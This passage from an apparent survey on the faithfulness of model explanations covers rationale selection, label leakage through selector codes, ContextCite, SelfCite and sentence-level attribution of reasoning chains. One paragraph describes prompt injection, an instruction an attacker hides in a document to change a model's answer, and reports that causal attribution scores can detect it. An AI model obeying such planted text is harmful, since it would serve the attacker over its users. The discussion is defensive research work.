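The attention weights only have to identify text that the second classifier can use to make its decision. They don't have to explain the first classifier, because nobody uses its decisions. Jain and colleagues call the result faithful by construction.

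FRESH with attention scores reached an F1 of 0.94 on film reviews from 30% of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model that read everything. On single sentences from film reviews, F1 fell further, from 0.90 to 0.81. Lei and colleagues' method reached 0.87 and 0.74 on the same two tasks.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to label film reviews from the snippets alone. People labeled 92% of reviews correctly from unbroken snippets that FRESH had selected, and 84% from unbroken snippets chosen at random. Evidence in film reviews is so widespread that good accuracy from a snippet does little to show that it was the most important part.

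### Classifying from each sentence separately

FRESH still has a first model that reads the whole text and picks the snippet. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one network both to select and to predict, and it never reads two sentences together. Their main task is checking a claim against a Wikipedia article. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the article into sentences and pair each one with the claim. Add a candidate that contains only the claim, in case its wording is enough to guess the label.
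2. Run BERT on each candidate i separately to get a vector zᵢ, with one score for "supported" and one for "refuted".
3. Take the higher score as the candidate's confidence: cᵢ = max(zᵢ).
4. Turn the confidences into weights that sum to 1: wᵢ = exp(cᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ/τ).
5. During training, compute each candidate's loss, lᵢ = −log p(correct label | candidate i), and minimise the weighted total, Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ.
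6. After training, keep the label of the most confident candidate and show its sentence as the rationale.

The weights come from the same softmax formula as attention weights. In a network that attends to sentences, attention weights mix all the sentence vectors into one, whereas these weights multiply losses during training, and the final label comes from a single sentence. The constant τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the most confident candidate. The weights must sum to 1 because otherwise the network could reduce the total loss without limit by giving every candidate a large negative confidence.

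Suppose the claim is "The harbour bridge opened in 1932", which is true, and τ is 1. The article has three sentences, and the scores are invented.

| Candidate | Score for "supported" | Score for "refuted" | Confidence | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| "The harbour bridge is painted grey." | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| "It opened to traffic in 1932." | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
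| "Tolls ended in 1988." | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.17 |

The weighted loss is about 0.23, and more than half of it comes from the sentence about tolls, which favours the wrong label with moderate confidence. If training lowers that sentence's score for "refuted" to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.15. The network thus learns to make less confident predictions from uninformative sentences without anyone marking the informative ones. The label is "supported", and the reader sees "It opened to traffic in 1932."

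### Results on three tasks

Glockner and colleagues also trained a version with human-marked evidence, adding a loss that raises the correct label's score for marked sentences and lowers the model's confidence on unmarked ones. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Accuracy is the percentage of correct labels, and F1 measures how well the selected sentences match the marked ones.

| Model | Claims: accuracy | Claims: F1 | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: F1 | Questions: accuracy | Questions: F1 |
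|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on the full text | 90.2 | – | 90.1 | – | 67.7 | – |
| One sentence, no marked evidence in training | 90.1 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 40.4 | 66.8 | 21.4 |
| One sentence, marked evidence in training | 90.7 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 46.1 |

On claims, deciding from one sentence barely reduced performance. Without marked evidence in training, the model chose both the right label and the sentence annotators had marked for 72.2% of claims. For roughly another 18%, it chose the right label but an unmarked sentence. Some of those sentences may still be good evidence, since the annotations don't cover every valid sentence.

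Part of the high accuracy probably comes from the wording of the claims, because some phrases are much more common with one label than with the other. On a test set where such phrases don't predict the label, the single-sentence model's F1 for labels fell to 65.1, and ordinary BERT's to 64.5. The single-sentence model rarely selected the claim-only candidate, but every other candidate contains the claim too. A reader may therefore see a sensible sentence from the article even though the model based its decision largely on the claim's wording.

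Training with marked evidence gives more plausible rationales, but some of them may be less faithful. Glockner and colleagues found signs of this in a version that could select two sentences when answering questions. In some cases, the supervised version chose the same sentence as the unsupervised one plus a second. When it labelled an answer "true" in these cases, the shared sentence alone gave the same label 96.8% of the time. The model probably selected the second sentence mostly because annotators had marked such sentences, not because it needed the sentence to decide.

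### A review that praises and then condemns

The film reviews show how much a model can lose by discarding context. One negative review spends four sentences praising both lead actors, their scenes together and a subplot, and then continues "but the film ultimately fails". A model that reads each sentence separately finds four positive sentences and one negative one, with no information to show that the last outweighs the others.

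Training on such reviews also gives the network contradictory signals, because every sentence in a negative review is labelled negative, including the praise. The network must either learn to call praise negative or become less confident about it, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews. On the development data, it recognised 93% of negative reviews but only 32% of positive ones. An article about a claim rarely causes this problem, because it usually has evidence on only one side.

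The selected sentences are still useful when the model is wrong. In a positive review of the political film *Primary Colors*, the model selected "so really it's scary", a remark about the subject matter, and labelled the review negative. Anyone who sees the sentence can tell what went wrong, whereas a more plausible rationale for the wrong label would have hidden the mistake.

### Questions that should need several sentences

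In the question-answering data, the model must decide whether a proposed answer is true, and the annotators' evidence always consists of at least two sentences. A model limited to one sentence should do badly, but it was right 66.8% of the time, less than a percentage point below BERT given the full passage.

The selected sentences suggest how the model managed this. When it labelled an answer "true", the sentence it selected usually shared many words with that answer. In one example, the question is where Jenny and her friends fell asleep, and the proposed answer is "in the water". The model selected "They changed into their bathing suits and went to the water" and wrongly labelled the answer true.

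Glockner and colleagues then built a simple classifier that picks the sentence with the most word overlap and bases its decision only on that sentence's overlap with the question and with the answer. Its F1 was 58.1, compared with 67.3 for BERT and 36.3 for always choosing the more common label. They also grouped the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had answered them correctly. On the 2,314 questions that all three got right, BERT with the full passage had an F1 of 93.3. On the 641 that none got right, its F1 was 11.8, far below what guessing would achieve. Wrong labels in the data may explain some of that result, but the result suggests that BERT was making the same mistakes as the single-sentence models, for the same reasons, even though it could read the whole passage.

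For answers labelled "false", the displayed sentence can be misleading. It was part of the marked evidence for 79.4% of the model's correct "true" predictions, but only 36.2% of its correct "false" predictions. The model seems to predict "false" when no sentence strongly supports the answer, and a single sentence can't show that the others lacked evidence.

The results also vary with the random seed. With one of the three seeds, the model never selected a marked sentence, yet 61.3% of its labels were correct.

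### What the design guarantees

The model that Glockner and colleagues built calculates its label from the claim and one selected sentence of the document. It scores each candidate sentence using only the claim and that sentence, so deleting any or all of the unselected sentences would leave both the selection and the label unchanged. This doesn't hold for FRESH or for the networks that Lei and colleagues trained, because their selectors read the whole text and might pick something else if part of it were missing.

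Adding a sentence could reverse the label, because a new sentence with a higher confidence would replace the selected one. The label therefore depends on the unselected sentences too, but only in that none of them has a higher confidence. Deleting the selected sentence may leave the label unchanged if the sentence with the next-highest confidence favours the same label.

The guarantee also applies only to the sentence as a whole. It does not show which words in the sentence mattered, whether the model relied more on the claim than on the sentence, or why this sentence had the highest confidence. A heatmap of BERT's attention weights within the sentence would have the same problems as a heatmap over a longer text.

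Because the model reads each sentence separately, it also can't follow references between sentences, such as what "It" refers to in the bridge example. If the first sentence were about a ferry terminal, "It opened to traffic in 1932" would get exactly the same scores, and the model would probably still call the claim about the bridge supported. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warn that attackers might exploit it, and recommend always showing the selected sentence in its original context, where a reader can notice such a mistake.

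### Selections that carry the answer

A selector that reads the whole text can choose the label itself and signal it to the predictor through the word it selects. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can learn to get every label right from the position of the word, whatever the word is. The rationale is short, sufficient and the only text that the predictor received, but it does not explain the decision.

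In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that joint training can reward such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution never needs to select more than one feature. In one experiment with handwritten digits, the selector passed a single pixel from each image to the predictor, which identified 96% of the digits. One pixel can't show a digit's shape, but its location can indicate to the predictor which digit the selector has recognised.

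They also proved that a selector can hide information that determines which evidence is relevant. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the test result to choose between them but pass on only the chosen image, so a doctor wouldn't see the result that made it relevant.

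A rationale can look sensible without showing the real reason for a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, imagine a review of a film about the history of Iran whose writer is "only disappointed that it's so short". Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It could decide on "negative" because of that word but pass "disappointed" to the predictor, which reliably gives that word the same label. A reader would think the model had misunderstood a mild complaint, not that it had reacted to "Iran".

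Jacovi and Goldberg tested real models for codes by training another classifier to predict a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | IMDB film reviews, two labels | AG News, four labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Lei and colleagues | 69.1 | 41.4 |
| FRESH | 54.2 | 35.4 |

The positions contain some information about the decision in both models, though less in FRESH. Training the parts separately doesn't remove the problem completely, because the first classifier in FRESH has learned the labels and the last one can learn any pattern in the snippets. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that this result doesn't prove that the predictors use the positions. The positions could also be related to the decision for another reason, such as negative reviewers tending to give their verdict at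 a different point in the review.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) turns the idea into a formal condition. A selector leaks the label unless

p(label | selected text, chosen by this selector) = p(label | selected text)

If a selector selects a full stop only for positive reviews, the left side is 1 for the label "positive". The right side is about 0.5 if the two labels are equally common, because nearly every review contains a full stop.

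Jethani and colleagues use a similar comparison in their test, EVAL-X. They train a separate evaluator on randomly chosen parts of the inputs, then test it on the features the selector chose. The evaluator never trained with that selector, so it can't have learned the code, and its accuracy falls if the selected features are uninformative by themselves. A predictor retrained on the selector's choices could learn the same code, so retraining would not work as a test.

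The method that Glockner and colleagues devised leaves much less room for codes. The same network produces a sentence's confidence and its label from only the claim and that sentence, so the choice of sentence can't carry information from elsewhere in the document. The choice can still determine the label when sentences support different ones. In the mixed film review, the reader would see one sentence that supports the label, but wouldn't see that the network was almost as confident in the opposite label for another sentence.

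### Repairs and alternatives in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to fix joint training. Yu and colleagues added a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left out, and trained the selector to make that prediction difficult. This penalises a selector that passes on only a full stop, because it leaves out all the real evidence. But Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that such repairs can still fail. In one of their examples, a model labelled a beer's appearance positive and gave "." as the rationale.

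They argue that the trouble can start before the selector has learned anything useful. They trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review, and its training accuracy reached about 95%. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments probably contained little real evidence, although unfamiliar input may also have lowered that figure. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised accidental patterns. In joint training, however, its high training accuracy would reinforce the selector's choice of similar fragments.

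To fix this, they add a second selector, the attacker, which searches each review for words that make the predictor output the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The researchers then train the predictor to give each label equal probability when its input is the attacker's selection. On beer appearance, with about 10% of the words selected, this raised the F1 against human-marked evidence from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. The gains were smaller in most other settings. The attack is harder to interpret for mixed reviews, where the attacker may find real praise in a negative text.

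Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, use a model that classifies the full text instead of selecting part of it first. The model also scores each token for each label. Training adjusts the scores so that the highlighted text alone produces the correct label and the remaining text doesn't. The classifier is never trained on these altered texts, so the selection can't determine the label and the classifier doesn't have to work from less text. Jacovi and Goldberg had recommended a similar order, in which the model decides first and then finds text that leads it to the same decision.

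This order avoids secret codes and much of the loss of accuracy, but it no longer guarantees that the rest of the text had no effect on the decision. Although Brinner and Zarrieß say that their training method ensures faithful rationales, a classifier that has read the whole text may have used sentences that its rationale leaves out. Checking this requires ablation, as with any other attribution.

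The newer select-then-predict experiments still mostly use small classifiers. Liu and colleagues used recurrent networks and BERT, and suggest that the selected text could serve as cleaner training data for large language models. Developers who use a large language model as the classifier often ask it to quote its evidence, but the quoted text may not be what the model used. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applied the two ERASER measures to such quotations in predictions about clinical trials. When the researchers deleted the passages that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had cited, it returned exactly the same probability for 37% of the trial protocols. Some of these protocols may repeat the evidence elsewhere, but the quotations still don't show what the predictions depended on.

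## Tracing a language model's answer and reasoning to whole sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of citation in answers that a language model draws from documents. A citation is corroborative if the cited sentence supports the model's statement, and contributive if the sentence caused the model to make it. Readers tend to assume that a cited sentence does both. Suppose a report says that sales fell by 3% and the model writes that they rose by 3%. No sentence supports the statement, but one sentence caused it, and a reader who sees that sentence can spot the mistake. A sentence can also support a statement without causing it, as in the earlier example of software documentation that supports an answer the model had already learned.

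### Deleting random sets of sentences

ContextCite looks for causes. It works in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Make altered texts by dropping each sentence with probability one half.
3. For each altered text, run the model and record the probability p of its original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and fit a weighted sum that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

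The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, on the size of the weights. This method, called LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero. To explain one statement in a longer answer, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given everything the model wrote before it.

Suppose someone asks a model whether a hiking trail is suitable for children, and it answers "No". The text given to the model has three sentences: "Rangers recommend the trail for adults only", "It passes several unfenced cliffs" and "The car park has forty spaces". The probabilities below are invented, and the car park sentence does not affect them.

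| Relevant sentences left in the text | Probability of "No" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rangers and cliffs | 0.95 | 3 |
| Rangers | 0.88 | 2 |
| Cliffs | 0.73 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the fit gives a score of 2 to the rangers sentence, 1 to the cliffs sentence and 0 to the car park sentence. The table also shows why ContextCite uses log-odds. Adding the rangers sentence raises the probability by 0.38 if the cliffs sentence is missing but by only 0.22 if it is present, because a probability can't exceed 1. The log-odds rise by 2 in both cases, so a plain sum of the scores fits.

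ContextCite needs few altered texts. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 were enough for a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need about as many altered texts as there are sentences. ContextCite uses LASSO, which needs fewer when only a few sentences matter, and in this example two sentences were responsible for most of the answer. The number of altered texts LASSO needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences.

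### How well the scores predict

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on news summaries and two question sets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They scored it by the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score (LDS), two removal measures they later used for AT2. With 32 altered texts, ContextCite matched or beat gradient scores, leave-one-out, semantic similarity and average attention. Average attention came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini.

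Trinh and colleagues later ran ContextCite on the same three tasks with Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. With Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's LDS was 0.87 to 0.97, out of a maximum of 1, while a fast approximation of leave-one-out scored 0.76 to 0.88. But with Qwen3-8B, removing the approximation's top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's probability more than removing ContextCite's did, on all three tasks. This test favors leave-one-out because leave-one-out measures exactly that effect.

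Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the same method to score single words, on questions that require counting or arithmetic, and the LDS was lower than for sentences. They suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do. Because the scoring method stayed the same, this is evidence for using sentences as the unit, at least in methods that delete text and add up the effects.

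Scores that measure what caused an answer can also expose a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to change the model's answer. A citation that only has to support the answer might never point to such an instruction. The main text of the ContextCite paper reports that the injected text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. Its appendix reports 98.8% for Llama-3-8B, but only 85% and 90% for two kinds of attack on Phi-3-mini.

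### Repeated facts and broken references

ContextCite has trouble with facts that appear more than once. Suppose the trail description gives the rangers' advice twice and doesn't mention cliffs. The log-odds of "No" are 2 if at least one version is present and 0 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of 0, because deleting only one doesn't change the log-odds. ContextCite does better, because a quarter of its altered texts lack both sentences. Without the penalty, and with enough altered texts, it gives each sentence a score of 1.

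This credit shrinks quickly with more repetition. If k sentences give the same advice, each one matters only when all the others are missing, so its score is

2 × (½)^(k−1)

With five such sentences, each scores 0.125, and the penalty may reduce each score to zero. On average, only one altered text in 32 lacks all five, so with 32 altered texts there is about a 36% chance that ContextCite never tests the answer without the advice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure and recommend setting aside a few altered texts to check whether the fitted sum predicts their results.

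Trinh and colleagues made similar measurements on passages, using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Giving the model only the passage that ContextCite ranked first produced 57% of the accuracy gain from giving it the full text. Removing that passage from the full text reduced the gain by only 7%, presumably because other passages contained the same information.

Deleting sentences can also break references, as it can with GUTEK. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a pronoun may then appear to refer to the wrong person.

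ContextCite can also miss a source that the model has already restated. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the birth year in the supplied text, but the model can get the year from its own first sentence. Deleting the original source hardly affects the second sentence, so ContextCite may find no source for it.

### Training a model to cite what it used

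ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every answer. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, instead train a model to write better citations itself. The model reads a text with numbered sentences and lists the relevant numbers after each statement. If r is the statement, C the full text and E the cited sentences, the training rewards

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

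The reward is the sum of two terms. The first is how far the statement's log-probability falls when the cited sentences are removed, and the second is how much it changes when only those sentences are kept. The terms correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER, but they use logarithms and reverse the sign of sufficiency. If a statement has a probability of 0.6 with the full text, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.5 with only those sentences, the first term is log(0.6/0.05) = 2.5 and the second is log(0.5/0.6) = −0.2, so the reward is 2.3.

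The reward handles repeated facts better than leave-one-out because it removes all the cited sentences together. If two sentences state the same fact, the reward is almost zero for citing only one of them and large for citing both.

Chuang and colleagues started with a model that others had trained to cite sentences. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. They used 2,000 questions to train the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so in one version the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, and its citation F1 on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences prevented this, and F1 rose to 71.5.

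The table gives the average citation F1 over five tasks.

| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 altered texts | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 altered texts | 68.9 |
| Original citing model | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| After SelfCite training | 77.9 |
| After training, best of ten citations | 79.1 |

These figures measure whether the cited sentences support each statement, as judged by GPT-4o. Nobody checked whether the model had used those sentences. ContextCite is designed to find the sentences that caused the model's output, so its lower F1 doesn't show that it is worse at finding them. The two methods also started from different models, and only SelfCite's had been trained to cite. SelfCite's training reward measures causal influence, but the benchmark only shows that rewarding influence also improved support.

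### When the model already knows the answer

Facts a model has already learned also affect SelfCite's training. If a statement has a probability of 0.9 with or without the cited sentence, the SelfCite reward is about zero, the same as for an irrelevant citation. Trinh and colleagues criticise SelfCite for this reason. Training on such examples does little to teach a model to cite the sentence that a reader would need to check the statement.

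To test how much prior knowledge matters, they fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts and asked them 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from other texts. Scores fell after fine-tuning for the three methods that measure the answer's probability, including ContextCite. The rankings also changed substantially in all three models, not just Llama 3 8B, with overlaps of 0.34 to 0.56.

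Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their choice of questions makes this weaker evidence against the scores. The fine-tuned model could answer all of them without any passages, so removing a passage should have had little effect whether or not the model had learned it. A removal score therefore has no obvious way to tell the two kinds apart.

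A sentence may therefore score low for at least three reasons: it is irrelevant, another sentence repeats it, or the model already learned the same information in training. Running the model with no documents would help identify the last case.

The ContextCite paper combines influence with support in one of its tests. It gives a model the highest-scoring sentences for an answer and asks whether they show that the answer is correct. The model judged answers more reliably this way than when it was given the full text. But if the model answered from memory, the highest-scoring sentences may be unrelated to the answer, and a correct answer would then look unsupported.

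### Models that reveal only their text

ContextCite and SelfCite need the probability of a given answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Rezaee and colleagues avoid this by training their own small networks on a model's prompts and answers. One network learns to distinguish real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones. A second learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones fit a given answer sentence well and the rest fit it badly. The networks have about 181 million parameters in total, far fewer than the models they explain, which include GPT-4o-mini.

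A sentence can support an answer without having influenced it. In one test, the first network had to choose between a true source and a sentence on the same topic that didn't imply the answer. It chose correctly 95% of the time, but another language model had written the examples, and the correct choice was the sentence that supported the answer.

In another test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote biographies from lists of facts. The small network's top-ranked sentence was among those that attention rollout scored highest 71% of the time. It was among those that leave-one-out, which measures how removing a sentence affects the output, scored highest 58% of the time. The network's rankings therefore matched a summary of attention more often than a causal test. Users of a closed model can run a rough causal test by removing the selected sentences, asking the model again and comparing the answers.

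### Sentences in a model's own reasoning

Reasoning models write many sentences before they answer, and each sentence can influence later ones. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, asked which sentences matter most. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

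Earlier researchers had interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This misses sentences that start a useful line of work, because the model has to answer before doing that work. Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model continue and measured each sentence's importance in three ways.

**Resampling.** They ran the model 100 times from just before a sentence, so that it wrote a new sentence there and carried on to an answer, and 100 times from just after the original sentence. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original. The sentence's importance is

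KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

Suppose the model answers "19" in 90% of runs and "20" in 10% after the original sentence, but "19" in 40% and "20" in 60% after a different sentence. The original sentence's importance is 0.4 log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. It would be 0 if the model gave each answer equally often after both sentences.

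The receiver-head method averages each attention head's weights between pairs of sentences, ignoring pairs fewer than four sentences apart. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it gets from later sentences in these heads.

**Blocking attention.** They stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This aims to isolate direct effects. Resampling also includes indirect effects, where one sentence influences another, which then influences the answer.

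Sentences that make a plan or express doubt mattered more by the resampling measure than those that recall facts or calculate. Receiver heads also attended more to sentences that plan, express doubt or check than to those that calculate. But calculations caused the largest changes in forced answers.

In one example, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 it suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which eventually leads it to the correct answer. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence, but forcing an immediate answer doesn't.

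The later calculations are still useful, but they get low scores from resampling because the model will probably do the same arithmetic in any run once it has generated a plan to convert the number. A low score can mean that a step was predictable, even if the answer depended on its result.

### How far the three measures agree

Bogdan and colleagues compared the measures within each solution and averaged the rank correlations.

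| Measures compared | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 |
| Receiver heads and blocking attention | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 |
| Blocking attention and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 |
| Blocking attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 |

The agreement is consistent but weak. The correlation between receiver heads and resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 solutions, but a correlation of 0.2 means one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, because the two methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. Their reasoning is sound, but repeating the resampling and comparing the two sets of scores would show how much noise there is. Blocking attention also puts the model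 in an unfamiliar situation, which may distort its predictions.

Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence's position also affects its receiver-head score. Attention weights sum to 1, so a prominent sentence late in the solution shares attention with many earlier ones, which lowers its score. But a late sentence is also closer, on average, to the sentences that follow it, and nearby sentences get more attention, which raises its score. These effects need not cancel out.

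Leaving out pairs of neighbouring sentences removes only part of the second effect. Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs that position explained their findings and found none, but they didn't adjust the scores for it. Position could create some agreement by itself if it also affects the resampling scores. It could also distort comparisons between kinds of sentences, since problem setup tends to come early and checking tends to come late. Comparing sentences at similar positions would be a better test.

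### Following influence from sentence to sentence

In the birth-year example, ContextCite missed the source because the source affected the answer through a sentence the model had written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that consider only the direct effect of the prompt. For each generated sentence, their method, CAGE, scores the effect of every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote. It replaces negative scores with zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and adds up the products.

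Suppose "He is 34 years old" gets 0.7 of its influence from "He was born in 1990", 0.1 directly from the source sentence and 0.2 from the question. The birth-year statement gets 0.9 from the source and 0.1 from the question. The source's total influence on the age is

0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73

The question's total is 0.27. A method that counts only direct effects would have ranked the question above the source.

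Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five existing scoring methods and removed prompt sentences in order of their scores. The answer's probability fell faster with CAGE in all 80 comparisons in their main results. They also report that CAGE covered the relevant sentences better in mathematics problems padded with irrelevant ones, but this measure is flawed. It counts a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal split among the relevant sentences. With three relevant sentences and three irrelevant ones, a method that gives all six the same score is counted as covering every relevant sentence.

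Because CAGE scales the scores for each generated sentence to sum to 1, it can't show that the model wrote a sentence from memory, without relying on anything in the text. It also discards negative scores, so it leaves out evidence against a statement. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, object to methods that score a step only by its effect on the final answer, since these ignore its effects on the steps in between. Their method, AttriCoT, models the log-probability of each step as a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the text:

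log p(step t) = constant + Σ (weight of part j on step t) × (1 if part j is present, 0 if not)

AttriCoT removes one part of the question or solution at a time and measures the effect on all later steps in a single run, so a question and solution with 150 parts take about 150 runs. Resampling a solution of 144 sentences takes more than 14,000 runs, and the model writes new text in each. Resampling also shows what the model might have written instead, whereas AttriCoT explains only the solution the user sees.

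To test the rankings, Wei and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts and measured how much the probability of later steps fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT's overall effect was 3% to 19% larger than that of the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model. AttriCoT also did better in nearly all the other tests. The comparison favours AttriCoT somewhat, because AttriCoT estimates the quantity the test measures, the log-probability of the text after a removal. The attention-blocking method instead measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens.

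### Why removing one sentence is not enough

The removals used to build a causal model limit what it can show. When AttriCoT removes one part at a time and applies no penalty, each weight equals the drop in log-probability from removing that part. AttriCoT then can't detect repeated steps any better than leave-one-out can. Wei and colleagues list this simple form of removal among their method's limitations.

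Reasoning models repeat themselves a lot. In the hexadecimal problem, the model reaches 419,430 in sentence 32, repeats it in the next sentence, then checks the calculation and gets the same number again. If sentence 32 is removed, the number still appears in several other places, where later steps can use it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) counts one step as a cause of another only if removing it, with the other steps intact, changes what the later one means. By that standard, perhaps none of the sentences that state 419,430 would count as a cause of the conclusion, even if the model would fail if all of them were removed.

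*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that when steps were removed one at a time, at most 8.9% were critical in any combination of model and test, and in one combination none were. The paper concludes that over 90% of steps are individually dispensable. This doesn't mean that a model could do without 90% of its steps at once, because two steps may supply the same necessary information, in which case either can be removed but not both.

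The same result could lead a researcher to dismiss the reasoning as decorative. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) warns that if a model has several routes to an answer, its steps would look decorative even if it used them. The paper adds that a model may compensate for a missing step, which would make the step look less important than it was.

A version of AttriCoT that also removes random pairs of sentences takes twice as many runs and usually improves the results by less than 1%. With 150 sentences there are 11,175 possible pairs, and this version tries about 150 of them, so it has roughly a 1.3% chance of testing any particular pair. Even if it finds two sentences that duplicate each other, it can't represent them properly because, like AT2, it uses a plain sum.

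Other researchers remove larger groups of steps. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that intervening on single steps revealed no useful distinction between kinds of steps. Partly for that reason, its main experiments keep a selected group of steps and remove all the others. This shows whether the group is enough for the answer, but another group might have been enough too.

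*Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) instead builds a graph that records when one step merely repeats another, and it counts the repetition as redundant rather than as a contribution. The graph could help researchers find the sentences they need to remove together. But its links describe how the steps are related in content, so researchers would still need a removal test to find out what the model used.

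### What this means for the case against attention

The correlations in *Thought Anchors* are no stronger than many that researchers have used as evidence against attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace found correlations of about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out for film reviews, and took them as a sign that attention doesn't explain a classifier's output. Bogdan and colleagues treat the correlations of about 0.2 in *Thought Anchors* as encouraging. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the two papers used different correlation measures, units and models, but the conclusions differ mostly because the researchers asked different questions. A weak correlation is enough to show that attention contains some information about influence, but not to justify reading the most attended sentence as the reason for an answer.

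Receiver heads are also only a selected subset of the model's attention heads. To check whether they matter to the model, Bogdan and colleagues disabled 512 of its 1,920 heads. Accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the heads that concentrated most on particular sentences, and to 37% when they disabled mostly other heads from the same layers. Disabling 128 heads caused no significant drop in either case. The model therefore seems to rely somewhat more on receiver heads than on others, but this doesn't show that its answer depends on the sentences that get the most attention.

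Blocking attention to a sentence is a form of ablation, and it can reveal a large effect from a sentence whose attention weights were small. Its results therefore shouldn't count as evidence that attention weights are good explanations. The results also depend on where in the model a researcher intervenes. Wei and colleagues tried a version of AttriCoT that needs less compute because it sets attention weights to zero in only one layer and estimates the effect on the output from there. In the removal test, its rankings had only about a third to a half of the effect of AttriCoT's.

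Average attention did well in the ContextCite tests with one model and badly with another, and the heatmaps alone could not have shown which model was which. AT2 made attention more reliable by using ablations to learn how much weight to give each head. Receiver-head scores could similarly help researchers choose which sentences to test in long solutions, where reading attention takes much less compute than resampling every sentence. Researchers would also have to test some low-scoring sentences, since with a correlation of 0.2, many influential sentences could get little attention from the receiver heads.

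## Explanations that a model writes in its own sentences

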